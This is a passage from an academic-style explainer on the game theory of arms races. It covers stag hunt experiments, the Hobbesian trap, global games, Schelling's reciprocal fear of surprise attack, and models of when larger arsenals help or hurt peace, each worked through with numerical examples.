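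Mailath attributes the result to the order in which the model takes its limits. The model first lets time run to infinity and only then makes mistakes vanishingly rare, so the starting point stops mattering. Over any period a government would care about, however, the starting point may matter a great deal, and countries that begin unarmed could stay unarmed throughout.

Selection can be much faster when players deal only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in another 1993 paper that Mailath describes. If the 100 players form a circle and each plays only the two next to it, two adjacent players who arm by mistake each have one armed neighbour, as do the players on either side of the pair. With one of their two neighbours refraining, these four players are at 50 percent, well short of 87.5, so they all arm in the next period. Arming then spreads by two players per period until it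 covers the whole circle, about 49 periods after the mistake. With a 1 percent error rate, some pair of neighbours errs together about once in 100 periods. States that worry mainly about the countries on their borders are more like players in this circle than players paired at random.

Even so, the model fits arms races only loosely. Its players never consider how their own behaviour might influence what others do later, which governments think about constantly. It also requires many players and many rounds, whereas two superpowers make a handful of large decisions against one opponent. The result can also depend on how players learn. In some models where they copy whoever has done well, instead of choosing the best reply to what others did, the population can end up in the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

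### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Experiments offer a more direct test. Most of the evidence comes from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, in which Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants and then ran their own. Players could not send each other messages in any of the pooled games. Here, hunting stag counts as refraining and hunting hare as arming. The researchers measure how robust restraint is by how likely the other player can be to arm before refraining stops being worthwhile. This limit is 100 percent minus the trust threshold, or 12.5 percent in the running example.

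Russell Cooper and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, published in 1992. Thirty people played 22 rounds of a game with a threshold of 80 percent, and each met every other player in the session twice. Players earned lottery chances, a method meant to remove the effect of any general dislike of gambling. The overwhelming majority of choices were to arm, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that "coordination failures always occur". John Van Huyck and colleagues had reported a similar result in 1990 with larger groups, in a game where payoffs depend on the lowest effort anyone makes. Their players quickly settled on the minimum effort, which carries the least strategic risk. The two results persuaded many economists that risk dominance determines how people play such games.

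The pooled data support this for thresholds as high as the one in the running example. Clark, Kay and Sefton had 40 people play a game with a threshold of exactly 87.5 percent, with a new partner every round. In the first round 52 percent refrained. By the eighth round nobody did. (Charness's Barcelona experiment is not in the pool, because Dal Bó and colleagues could not retrieve the data.)

Results are mixed at slightly lower thresholds. Several of the pooled games had a threshold of 80 percent, which still makes arming risk-dominant, but the share of players refraining in the eighth round ranged from 13 to 71 percent. The difference seems to depend partly on how often the same people met. The 13 percent comes from games where any pair met once or twice. In the others, groups of eight played 75 rounds, so a given pair could expect to meet about eleven times, and between 31 and 71 percent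 refrained. Rival states usually face each other for decades, so experiments with constantly changing partners may make restraint look harder than it is.

The earlier experiments covered a narrow range of thresholds, so Dal Bó and colleagues designed one with a wider range. In each of 15 rounds, 140 Brown University students made choices in 16 stag hunts shown on one screen, with thresholds from about 24 to 91 percent. They never met the same partner twice. Mutual restraint was always worth 90 points and mutual arming 60, while the payoffs for mismatched choices varied. At the end, the experimenters paid each student for one game picked at random. Half of the students earned $35 per 100 points, and their choices in some of the games were as follows.

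| Trust threshold | Risk-dominant choice | Refrained in round 1 | Refrained in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.9 percent | Arm | 39 percent | 11 percent |
| 85.7 percent | Arm | 51 percent | 21 percent |
| 80.0 percent | Arm | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 61.5 percent | Arm | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| 47.1 percent | Refrain | 59 percent | 40 percent |
| 43.5 percent | Refrain | 63 percent | 57 percent |
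| 23.5 percent | Refrain | 84 percent | 97 percent |

The running example falls between the first two rows. In those games, many students refrained at first but stopped in later rounds.

Risk dominance predicted the students' choices fairly well. By the last round, most students were making the risk-dominant choice in 14 of the 16 games. Payoff dominance, which always predicts restraint, matched the majority in only 7. But the majorities were sometimes small, and groups playing the same game could end up making different choices. In the game with the 43.5 percent threshold, more than 90 percent of one group ended up refraining and less than 20 percent of another. The table also shows that more students refrained at a threshold of 80 percent, where arming is risk-dominant, than at 47.1 percent, where it isn't.

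In this experiment, changing the threshold made little difference while it stayed above 50 percent, but a large difference below that. If governments behaved like these students, raising the danger of mutual arming in the running example from 2 to 6 percent would change very little, because the threshold would only fall from 87.5 to 75 percent.

Students who played one game at a time were more willing to refrain. When Dal Bó and colleagues gave new participants only the game with the 61.5 percent threshold, restraint became more common over the rounds and reached high levels, even though arming was risk-dominant. To test whether the 16-game screen had reduced restraint because it was harder to think about, they tried a single game with five options instead of two. People still refrained about as often as in the two-option version, which counts against that explanation. Evidently, people's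 choices depend on the setting in which they meet the game as well as on its payoffs.

People seem to arm because they are uncertain about the other person in particular, not because they dislike gambling. The other half of the Brown students played for lottery chances, as Cooper's participants had, and by the last round their choices did not differ significantly from those of the students who played for money.

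Players may not reach an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half of the participants made the choice that leads to such an equilibrium.

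## How doubt about the other side can remove the peaceful equilibrium

So far, we have assumed each side's estimate of the chance that its rival will refrain from arming. Game theorists can also derive this estimate by specifying what each side knows about the other and working out what a rational rival would do. In several such models, mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium, even though both sides would very probably prefer it to every other outcome.

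Thomas Hobbes made the basic argument in the seventeenth century. He wrote that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would be glad to live within modest bounds, but they can't survive for long on defence alone, so they have to attack too. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) turned a version of this argument into a game in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, and *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) contains a simpler game that is easy to follow with numbers. Jervis had blamed the spiral of fear partly on leaders who do not understand it, but in these games both sides arm even though they understand it fully.

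### How fear spreads from type to type

Two governments each decide once, at the same time, whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets a payoff of 0. Arming lowers a government's payoff by c. A government gains μ if it arms and its rival doesn't, and loses d if its rival arms and it doesn't.

| | The other side refrains | The other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| **This side refrains** | 0 | −d |
| **This side arms** | μ − c | −c |

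So R = 0, T = μ − c, P = −c and S = −d. Subtracting 9 from every payoff in the running example gives payoffs of this form, with a gain μ of 1, a loss d of 9 and a cost c of 2.

Both governments know the gain and the loss, but each knows only its own cost of arming. Besides money, that cost reflects what else a leader wants to do with the resources, and it is lower for a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons. Baliga and Sjöström think these factors depend mostly on the particular country and leader, so they treat the two costs as independent, which means a government can't infer its rival's cost from its own.

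A government with a cost below μ is a dominant-strategy hawk and prefers to arm whatever its rival does. One with a cost above d is a dominant-strategy dove and prefers to refrain whatever its rival does. A government with a cost between μ and d wants to match its rival, and two such governments play an assurance game.

Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 10, and every cost from 0 to 9 is equally likely. One government in nine is a hawk, and there are no doves. The chance that both governments are of the matching kind is 64 in 81, or 79 percent.

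A government whose cost of arming is 1.5 would refrain if it were sure that its rival would too, but the rival has a 1 in 9 chance of being a hawk. Refraining therefore loses at least 10/9, or about 1.11 points, on average. If only hawks arm, arming costs 1.5 points and gains 1 point eight times out of nine, for an average loss of about 0.61. The government therefore does better by arming, and its advantage from arming grows if other rivals arm as well.

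The same calculation applies to every government with a cost below 2. But if all of them arm, the chance of facing an armed rival is 2 in 9, which is enough to make governments with costs between 2 and 3 arm. Their arming raises the chance to 3 in 9, and so on.

| Governments already sure to arm | Chance that the rival is one of them | Governments that now do better to arm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost below 1 (the hawks) | 1 in 9 | Cost below 2 |
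| Cost below 2 | 2 in 9 | Cost below 3 |
| Cost below 3 | 3 in 9 | Cost below 4 |
| … | … | … |
| Cost below 8 | 8 in 9 | Cost below 9 |

In general, if rivals with costs below x arm, a government does better to arm when its own cost is below

μ + F(x)(d − μ),

where F(x) is the share of governments with costs below x. In the example this comes to 1 + x, so the cutoff climbs one point at a time until it reaches 9 and everyone arms.

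The trust threshold also shows why the climb never stops. A government with cost c has a threshold of (10 − c)/9. If every government with a lower cost arms, the chance that the rival refrains is at most (9 − c)/9. That maximum is one ninth below the threshold, whatever the government's cost.

Each side incurs its cost of arming, 4.5 points on average, and gains nothing. Every type, including the hawks, would prefer mutual restraint. Even two governments with costs of 8 both arm. If they knew each other's costs, each would need only 22 percent confidence that the other would hold back, and restraint would be the risk-dominant choice. Baliga and Sjöström point out that their result does not depend on risk dominance, because neither side knows anything about the other's payoffs beyond the general odds.

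Making hawks rarer does not help much. If the gain from arming alone is 0.1 instead of 1, only one government in 90 is a hawk, but the cutoff still passes 9. It takes 25 rounds to do so instead of nine rounds. If the gain is exactly zero, there are no hawks to start the cutoff rising, and it is again an equilibrium for everyone to refrain.

### What stops the spread

Doves make a large difference. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12 instead of 0 to 9, so that one government in six is a dove and would rather be defenceless than pay for weapons. The cutoff still begins at 1, but each round now raises it by less than the one before. It rises to 1.75, then 2.31, then 2.73, and approaches 4 without passing it. A third of governments arm, and three quarters of those arm out of fear, since only governments with costs below 1 are hawks.

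A second process starts from the opposite case, in which every government except the doves arms. A government with a cost of 9 would still do better to refrain, because with a 1 in 6 chance of facing a dove it would lose about 8.3 points by refraining and 8.8 by arming. Its restraint reassures governments with slightly lower costs, so the cutoff falls from 10 to 8.5, then to 7.4 and 6.5, and it also settles at 4. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, call this the more benign spiral. Because both spirals end at the same cutoff, the game still has only one equilibrium, but now neither side arms in 4 pairings out of 9, one side arms in another 4, and both arm in 1.

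| Highest possible cost | Hawks | Doves | Cutoff | Governments that arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 percent | 0 | 9 | 100 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 0 | 10 | 100 percent |
| 11 | 9 percent | 9 percent | 5.5 | 50 percent |
| 12 | 8 percent | 17 percent | 4 | 33 percent |
| 15 | 7 percent | 33 percent | 2.5 | 17 percent |

Going from no doves to one in eleven halves the amount of arming. Whether the peaceful outcome disappears entirely therefore depends on whether both sides can rule out a rival so averse to arming that it would stay unarmed even if it were certain to face weapons. They can most easily rule out such a rival when a country caught unarmed could lose its independence, so that d is larger than any likely cost of arming.

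Baliga and Sjöström also find that a country's reputation for peacefulness can make its own government quicker to arm. In the example with costs up to 12, suppose both sides know that the second country's costs run from 1 to 13, so that it can't be a hawk. The second government then arms at any cost below about 2.7, the first only below about 2.3. A government with a cost of 2.5 would arm if it led the more peaceful country and refrain if it led the other, because the more peaceful country has more to fear from its rival. (The second country is still less likely to arm overall, since its costs tend to be higher.)

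Peace is possible without doves if low costs are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition gives the exact requirement for the case without doves: for every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c must be at least c/d. If it holds, the only equilibrium is for everyone to arm, as long as arming alone brings some gain, however small. An even distribution of costs satisfies the condition. If the share with costs below c is instead (c/9)², low costs are scarce and the condition fails. At a cost of 5, for example, the share is 31 percent, but the condition requires 50 percent. Hawks are then one government in 81, and the spread of arming can stop at a cutoff cost of about 1.15, with fewer than 2 percent of governments arming. Mutual arming also remains an equilibrium, so the game again has more than one.

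Fear also spreads only if there is an unbroken range of government types. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's 1997 model of the security dilemma has only two kinds of state, greedy ones and security seekers, and a few greedy states don't give the rest a reason to arm. The same thing happens in the example if one government in nine is a hawk and all the others have a cost of 5. Each of those governments needs to be 56 percent confident in the other side and is 89 percent confident. A cost of at least 2 for every government that isn't a hawk is enough to stop the spread.

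The trap also requires doubt on both sides, because arming cannot spread if one side's cost is public. In the original example, suppose the second government's cost is known to be at least 2. It does not need to arm if only hawks would arm against it. The first government knows this, so it can also refrain unless it is a hawk. That is possible in seven cases out of nine.

### Doubt about the situation

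Doubt can also come from military technology. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study a game in which two states are unsure whether the technology favours attack or defence. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it favours attack and an assurance game if it favours defence. The assurance game can have the same payoffs as the running example, in which case each state needs to be 87.5 percent confident that the other will refrain before it refrains itself.

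Let s be the balance between defence and attack. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when s is zero or below, and an assurance game when s is above zero. In the simplest version, the first state observes s exactly, while the second gets an estimate that may be off by up to one unit in either direction. Before observing anything, neither state has reason to expect one value of s more than another. Each therefore thinks the other's reading is within one unit of its own and equally likely to be higher or lower.

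A state with a reading of 3.5 is certain that the game is an assurance game. It is also certain that its rival is certain of this, and that the rival is certain that the first state is. Acharya and Ramsay call a state trustworthy if its best reply to restraint is restraint, so each state here knows that both are trustworthy. But the state is no longer certain further along the chain of "it knows that I know that it knows". Game theorists call this doubt about beliefs about beliefs higher-order doubt.

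In the only equilibrium, both states arm at every reading, however high. To see why, suppose that some readings lead to restraint, and take the lowest one at which either state refrains. A state with that reading thinks there is an even chance that its rival's reading is lower, in which case the rival arms. The chance that the rival refrains is therefore at most 50 percent, which is less than the 87.5 percent the state needs to refrain. So the state arms, which contradicts the supposition.

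Starting from the lowest readings gives the same result. A state with a reading below −1 is certain that it's in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it arms. Knowing this, a state with a reading below −0.25 can't be 87.5 percent sure that the other will show restraint, so it arms too. The next limits are 0.5, 1.25 and 2, and they keep rising by 0.75 without end. Measuring the technology more precisely doesn't change the result, because a smaller error makes the steps smaller but doesn't stop them.

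The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, some readings must be low enough for a state to be certain that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the chain of reasoning starts from those readings. Second, at every higher reading, each state must think it likely enough that its rival's reading is lower than its own. With the running example's payoffs, that probability must exceed 12.5 percent, and an even chance is well above that. If the trust threshold for restraint were only a third, an even chance of a lower reading would no longer rule restraint out, and Acharya and Ramsay note that states with high readings can then refrain.

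They relate the result to a dispute among scholars of international relations. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that fear can keep even states that want only security from cooperating. Defensive realists such as Charles Glaser reply that such states should manage it if they recognise each other for what they are. The theorem makes the first position logically coherent, but as Acharya and Ramsay stress, it leaves open when real states meet its assumptions. They think the assumptions suit the approach to the First World War, when governments disagreed about how far technology favoured attack. They exclude the Second, which they see as a case of a dissatisfied Germany. (Both this model and Baliga and Sjöström's have versions in which the sides talk first, with very different results.)

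### Global games

Acharya and Ramsay built on global games, a method that van Damme and Carlsson introduced in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player sees them with a small error. In van Damme and Carlsson's version of the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt the stag, and a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after hares gets x, which depends on how many hares are in the forest, and each hunter estimates x by looking around.

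If a hunter's estimate of the value of hares is above 1, he prefers them to a share of the stag and chases them whatever the other hunter does. If his estimate is exactly 1, there is an even chance that the other hunter's estimate is higher and that the other hunter is therefore chasing hares. The stag is then worth at most 0.5 to him, so he chases hares too. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates, down to 0.5, where the two options are equally good.

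The same argument works upward from low values of x. If x were below zero, a hare would be worse than nothing, and a hunter would go for the stag whatever the other did. A hunter who estimates x at zero thinks the other is at least as likely as not to go for the stag, so the stag is worth at least 0.5 to him. He therefore also prefers the stag at estimates slightly above zero, and repeating the argument extends this preference up to 0.5. So the hunters go for the stag if they estimate x at less than 0.5 and for hares if they estimate it at more. For every x between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria when the payoffs are known exactly, but only one when the estimates contain a small error.

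A hare worth 0.5 corresponds to a trust threshold of 50 percent, so this is the same as the risk-dominance rule. Harsanyi and Selten had to assume even odds as a starting point, but here the odds are even because neither hunter knows whether the other's estimate is above or below his own. In the running example, the rule selects arming by a wide margin.

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through an equivalent example about investment. They find it striking that the result holds however small the errors are, because the mere possibility of extreme payoffs affects choices far from the extremes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel have since used the method to study conflict.

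Acharya and Ramsay's model has no equivalent of the forest without hares, because no reading makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Arming therefore spreads upward, and no restraint spreads downward to stop it. Even if the model had a region where restraint was always best, restraint would not spread beyond it in the running example. A state at the edge of that region would see an even chance that its rival refrains, which is below the 87.5 percent threshold for refraining itself.

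Separate doubts on each side can have a very different effect from doubt about a shared situation. Van Damme and Carlsson show this by changing the stag hunt so that each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare too good to pass up. Suppose that chance is 5 percent, and that giving up the stag is ordinarily worth 87.5 percent as much as catching it. Two hunters can still hunt the stag together, because each is 95 percent sure of the other and needs to be only 87.5 percent sure. With four hunters, the chance that the other three all stay at their posts is only about 86 percent, so they can no longer hunt the stag together.

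Independent doubt therefore has to be wide to remove the peaceful equilibrium, as it is in Baliga and Sjöström's example, where costs could lie anywhere from 0 to 9. Even a tiny doubt about shared facts can remove it. Baliga and Sjöström treat both cases in one framework and, like Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin before them, find that either wide independent uncertainty or closely matched information can leave a single equilibrium.

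Where these results apply, the peaceful equilibrium does not exist, so two armed states are in the only equilibrium available to them, not the worse of two. A leader who wants a peaceful equilibrium would have to change what the two sides know about each other, or change the payoffs. Persuading each side to expect the other not to arm would not be enough, because neither could rationally expect it.

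### Whether anyone has such beliefs

Leaders don't reason through dozens of layers of belief. In the version of Acharya and Ramsay's game worked through above, ruling out restraint at a reading just under 50 takes 68 steps. A leader who stopped after five could rule out restraint only at readings below 2.75. Acharya and Ramsay don't take the chain literally, and call higher-order doubt a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how trustworthy others are and how others see them. Treating it as a metaphor makes the model more believable but weakens its conclusion, because restraint is impossible at every reading only if the chain has no end.

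Shorter chains of doubt are common. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 1999 report on India and Pakistan from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the report, people in India often said that Pakistan understood that India had no hostile designs on it, but many in Pakistan felt that a major Indian attack could put the nation's survival at risk. Indians who said this were wrong about what Pakistanis believed about India's intentions. Such a mistake could certainly feed an arms race, but it involves only one side's belief about the other's belief, whereas the chain in the theorem is endless.

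Morris and Shin argue that players need not follow the whole chain of reasoning. In games like the stag hunt with noisy estimates, a player can assume that every level of participation by the others is equally likely and pick the best reply. This leads to the same choice as working through every step. With one rival, the rule means assuming even odds that the rival will arm, and at those odds a government in the running example arms too. A crude rule can therefore reproduce the model's prediction, but a government with good evidence that its rival is peaceful has little reason to adopt it.

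Baliga and Sjöström also think it implausible for many conflicts that the errors should shrink to almost nothing, since each side would then be nearly certain of the other's payoffs. They find it just as unrealistic that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that both know them, and so on. No leader can be that sure of an enemy's costs and benefits from war. They therefore argue for assuming large, independent uncertainty.

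But their own model still assumes common knowledge, in this case of how costs are distributed. Both governments have to know the distribution, and each has to know that the other knows it. A government that can't judge its rival's temperament may be no better at judging how common each temperament is. The result also depends on the details of the distribution, as the examples with a few doves or with a gap above the hawks show. The first few steps of the argument, in which hawks frighten governments that are nearly hawks and these frighten some others, seem safest. The claim that the fear reaches every government is much more fragile.

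Evidence that both sides can see may bring back the peaceful equilibrium in global games. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among recent criticisms of the approach. The single equilibrium depends on how precise private information is compared with public information, and public information such as market prices can help players coordinate. They add that the precision of the signals is hard to settle when nobody knows what the signals correspond to in real life. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that with more than two players a single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one it is may depend on fine details of the noise.

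Experiments offer some support for this way of selecting equilibria. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the evidence as strong and cites studies from 2009 and 2014. Dal Bó and colleagues reported less favourable results from stag hunt games, in which many players refrained from arming even where it was risk-dominant. However, those players knew the payoffs exactly, so they didn't face the kind of doubt these models depend on.

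In all of these games, the two sides also meet only once, unlike real rivals. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) builds on a model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky in which successive generations of two groups meet in a stag hunt. Each generation is unsure whether the other group is of a "bad" type and sees that group's past actions only imperfectly. A misread action can then cause distrust, even if neither group wanted a conflict.

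## Why the armed equilibrium can be the more dangerous one

The armed equilibrium is stable in the sense that neither side gains by disarming alone. This stability does not measure how likely war is while both sides stay armed. If the running example's chances of catastrophe (1 percent unarmed, 2 percent armed) are yearly and never change, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 40 percent for an unarmed pair and 64 percent for an armed pair. The armed pair could go all 50 years without either side having a reason to disarm alone.

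In the example, weapons add danger by assumption. Whether they do in reality depends on how they might start wars and how many wars they prevent.

### Accidents and false alarms

Wars can start without anyone deciding that they are worth fighting. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, describes even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders as an imperfect decision system, especially in a crisis. Leaders must act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, so they may do something irrevocable because of a false alarm. Their decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished, and how forceful their advisers are. An officer with delegated authority may not choose what the president would have chosen. Schelling adds that reducing the risk of false alarms below a certain level may create worse dangers. For example, commanders who never react to a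 false alarm may also react too slowly to a real attack.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recall a near miss from 1983. A Soviet early warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant-colonel monitoring the system, did not pass the warning on because he decided it was a false alarm, which he later said was a guess.

Two unarmed states can't have this kind of accident. For armed states, the danger depends on how quickly they have to decide as well as on how many weapons they have. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has to launch them on warning, but one whose missiles would survive can wait to find out whether the attack is real. Missiles on submarines gave both superpowers this option during the Cold War, because an attacker could not find them all.

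### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

A nuclear power has little reason to launch first on purpose if its rival could still retaliate, but a conventional war between two such powers might escalate to nuclear war. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) describes several ways this could happen. During a war, commanders are more likely to mistake a faulty signal for a nuclear attack. Soldiers may misread a map or exceed their orders, and make a limited fight look like a threat to the other state's survival. One side may also bomb the other's communications and unintentionally weaken its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

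All of these become more likely the longer a war lasts, and wars between evenly matched armies tend to last longer. In Schram's model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

Here p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, n is the rate at which nuclear accidents happen, and α/(p(1 − p)) is the rate at which wars end conventionally. Suppose α is 1 and n is 0.01 a month. A war between equals (p = 0.5) then lasts about a week and has a 0.25 percent chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the war is shorter and its chance of turning nuclear is 0.09 percent. Arming therefore makes any war more likely to turn nuclear when it helps a weaker defender catch up with its rival, and less likely when it puts the defender far ahead.

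Nuclear risk also makes war less attractive. Schram finds that a higher n leads to fewer wars but makes each war more likely to turn nuclear. The total danger could therefore rise or fall.

Nuclear risk also doesn't always let a defender save money on conventional forces. To deter a challenger, the defender must be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect fighting to leave it worse off. Suppose war costs each side 5 points a month, and nuclear risk adds an expected loss of 1 point a month. If the disputed territory is worth 2 points to each side, the first condition is harder to meet. The defender needs a 60 percent chance of winning before it will fight without nuclear risk, and 67 percent with it, so it has to arm more. If the territory is worth 4 points, the second condition is harder to meet. The defender needs an 80 percent chance of winning to deter the challenger without nuclear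 risk, but only 67 percent with it.

Schram uses the model to interpret the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution within about eight days. Earlier theories would have predicted restraint, because the West might have intervened. Schram suggests that the Soviet Union used so much force partly to avoid a long crisis that could have turned nuclear. But only the defender can arm in his model, and he notes that some of the results might not hold if the challenger could arm too. His findings therefore apply more to deterrence than to arms races.

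### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling's best-known route to war does not require an accident. He illustrates it with a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Either may shoot first because he fears the other will shoot in self-defence.

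In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 paper for the RAND Corporation, Schelling asked whether this could happen to rational people who understand their situation. He rejected assigning a separate probability to each layer of suspicion (that the other person wants to attack, that he thinks I want to attack, that he thinks I think he does). Nothing would connect the layers, so each probability would be a new guess, and the list would end wherever the guesser chose to stop.

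So he turned to a game between two armed sides that each choose whether to attack or wait. The four payoff letters keep their meanings, with attacking in place of arming. If neither side attacks, each gets 1 (R). A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 (T), and its victim gets −0.5 (S). If both attack, each gets 0 (P). This is an assurance game with a trust threshold of 50 percent.

Schelling assumes that two sides will both wait if they can see that waiting is best for both. He then adds a chance, whose size both sides know, that a side attacks even when it has decided to wait, because it is irrational, others have misjudged its payoffs, or someone launches by mistake.

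| Chance that each side attacks anyway | Payoff from waiting if the other plans to wait | Payoff from attacking if the other plans to wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both wait |
| 80 percent | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |

One unreliable side is enough to make both sides attack. Suppose the chance is 80 percent for one side and 20 percent for the other. The more reliable side would get −0.14 by waiting and 0.1 by attacking, so it attacks. The unreliable side would prefer to wait if the other did too, but it can predict the attack, so it also attacks.

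Schelling looked for a "multiplier", through which small initial fears would build on each other and make war gradually more likely, but he did not find one in this model. If both chances are below 50 percent, neither side's fear of the other gives it any extra reason to attack. If either chance is above 50 percent, war is certain. In general, the limit is 100 percent minus the trust threshold, so it would be only 12.5 percent with the payoffs of the running example. Fear did spread gradually in Baliga and Sjöström's games, where each government could only guess at its rival's cost of arming, but Schelling's two sides know each other's chances exactly.

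He also found that a side can benefit from being unable to launch a surprise attack. Suppose the chance is 60 percent for the unreliable side and 20 percent for the steadier one. The steadier side gets 0.12 by waiting and 0.2 by attacking, so both attack and both end up with 0. If the steadier side could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing extra by attacking alone. It would then get 0.08 by waiting and 0 by attacking, so it would wait. Its rival would know this, and neither would choose to attack. The danger here comes from the advantage of striking first, which is much greater with some weapons than with others.

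### When more weapons help and when they hurt

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, ask how larger arsenals on both sides affect the chances of peace. They wanted to explain why many scholars credit nuclear weapons with keeping the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while many also blame the spread of semi-automatic guns for fuelling Africa's civil wars.

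In their model, two groups decide in each period whether to attack or stay peaceful, and the first attack starts a war. R is now the value of lasting peace, and T, P and S are the payoffs from attacking first, attacking at the same time, and being attacked first. Since T > P > S, mutual attack is always an equilibrium. A group could have two motives to attack. The predatory motive, T − R, is what it gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. The pre-emptive motive, P − S, is what it gains by attacking a neighbour that is about to attack.

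If both groups know all the payoffs, only the predatory motive matters. Peace is an equilibrium whenever R is at least T. Larger arsenals lower T because they make war more destructive, even for the group that starts it, so more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to sustain.

The result changes if each group judges the benefits of peace for itself and makes small errors. Neither can then be sure that the other thinks peace worth keeping. By the same kind of reasoning as in the global games described earlier, peace survives only if it is risk-dominant, which for two equal groups means

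R > T + (P − S).

Larger arsenals still lower T, but they may lower S faster than P, which makes it more urgent to strike first. Suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to each group.

| Weapons on both sides | T | P | S | Peace must be worth at least T if payoffs are known | Peace must be worth more than T + P − S if judgments differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Machine guns | 6 | 2 | −4 | 6 | 12 |
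| Nuclear weapons | −88 | −89 | −90 | −88 | −87 |

The numbers are only an illustration. If the groups know the payoffs, peace gets easier to keep with each step from spears to machine guns to nuclear weapons. If their judgments differ, peace is possible with spears and with nuclear weapons but not with machine guns. Machine guns make a surprise attack much worse for the victim than a war that both sides start together. A war with large nuclear arsenals destroys both groups no matter who starts it, so neither gains much by striking first.

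The last row assumes that the benefit of pre-empting is smallest when arsenals are very large. That is reasonable if both arsenals can survive an attack. If one side could destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground, S could be far below P even with nuclear weapons, and the result could be closer to the second row. The model also takes the size of the arsenals as given and leaves out accidents. It can show which weapons make a crisis more dangerous, but not whether two governments would choose to build them.

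In the version of the game with known payoffs, an unequal balance of weapons always makes peace harder because it tempts the stronger group to attack, but it can help preserve peace when the groups judge the payoffs differently. An overwhelmingly strong group has little to fear from a first strike, and its weak rival loses whether or not it strikes first, so neither has much reason to pre-empt. The weaker group must still keep enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

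In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008), Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that defensive weapons such as a missile shield protect a country against surprise attack, but also against retaliation if it attacks first. They find that the second effect usually outweighs the first if governments care enough about the future. An alliance that helps a member only when someone else attacks it first reduces fear without tempting the member to attack, as long as outsiders can tell who started the war.

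### The case for staying armed

Robert Aumann, who popularized the game in the running example, defended armament in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005). He said that American and Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons around the clock had prevented a hot war, and that disarming would have led to one. He argued from the theory of repeated games and offered no historical evidence.

In his example, Rowena can choose an even split, which gives her and Colin 10 each, or take 100 and leave him 1. Colin can then accept her decision or punish her by leaving them both with nothing. If they play only once, Rowena takes the 100 and Colin accepts, because 1 is better than nothing. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to punish her forever if she ever takes the 100. Taking it would earn her an extra 90 now but cost her 10 in every later year, so the threat deters her as long as a dollar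 next year is worth at least 90 cents to her today. A more elaborate set of threats, in which Rowena penalises Colin if he fails to punish her, makes it rational for him to carry out his threat.

Aumann concludes that without a world government, nations must keep their weapons to avoid using them. But in his example, Rowena can be greedy whether or not Colin can punish her, whereas disarmament would reduce both the ability to attack and the ability to punish. Disarmament makes war more likely if a state could still attack with hidden weapons, new weapons or ordinary armies, and less likely if it mostly removes the means of attack. Unlike Colin's threat, a bomber's weapons can go off by accident, so keeping them ready carries a risk that Aumann's game leaves out.

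Making war more destructive may not even discourage provocation. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) study a game in which each side can seize part of a disputed territory and leave the other to give way or fight. If war would be very destructive, the other side will concede more to avoid it, so seizing territory becomes more tempting. War can then become more likely, because both sides may seize territory at once. As in Chicken, the conflict comes from a lack of fear. They suggest this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars.

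*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) gives a more detailed account of how arming could lead to peace. In each period, two states choose whether to add one unit of arms to their stockpiles. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as its rival, and the gains from conquest cover the cost of the weapons needed to win.

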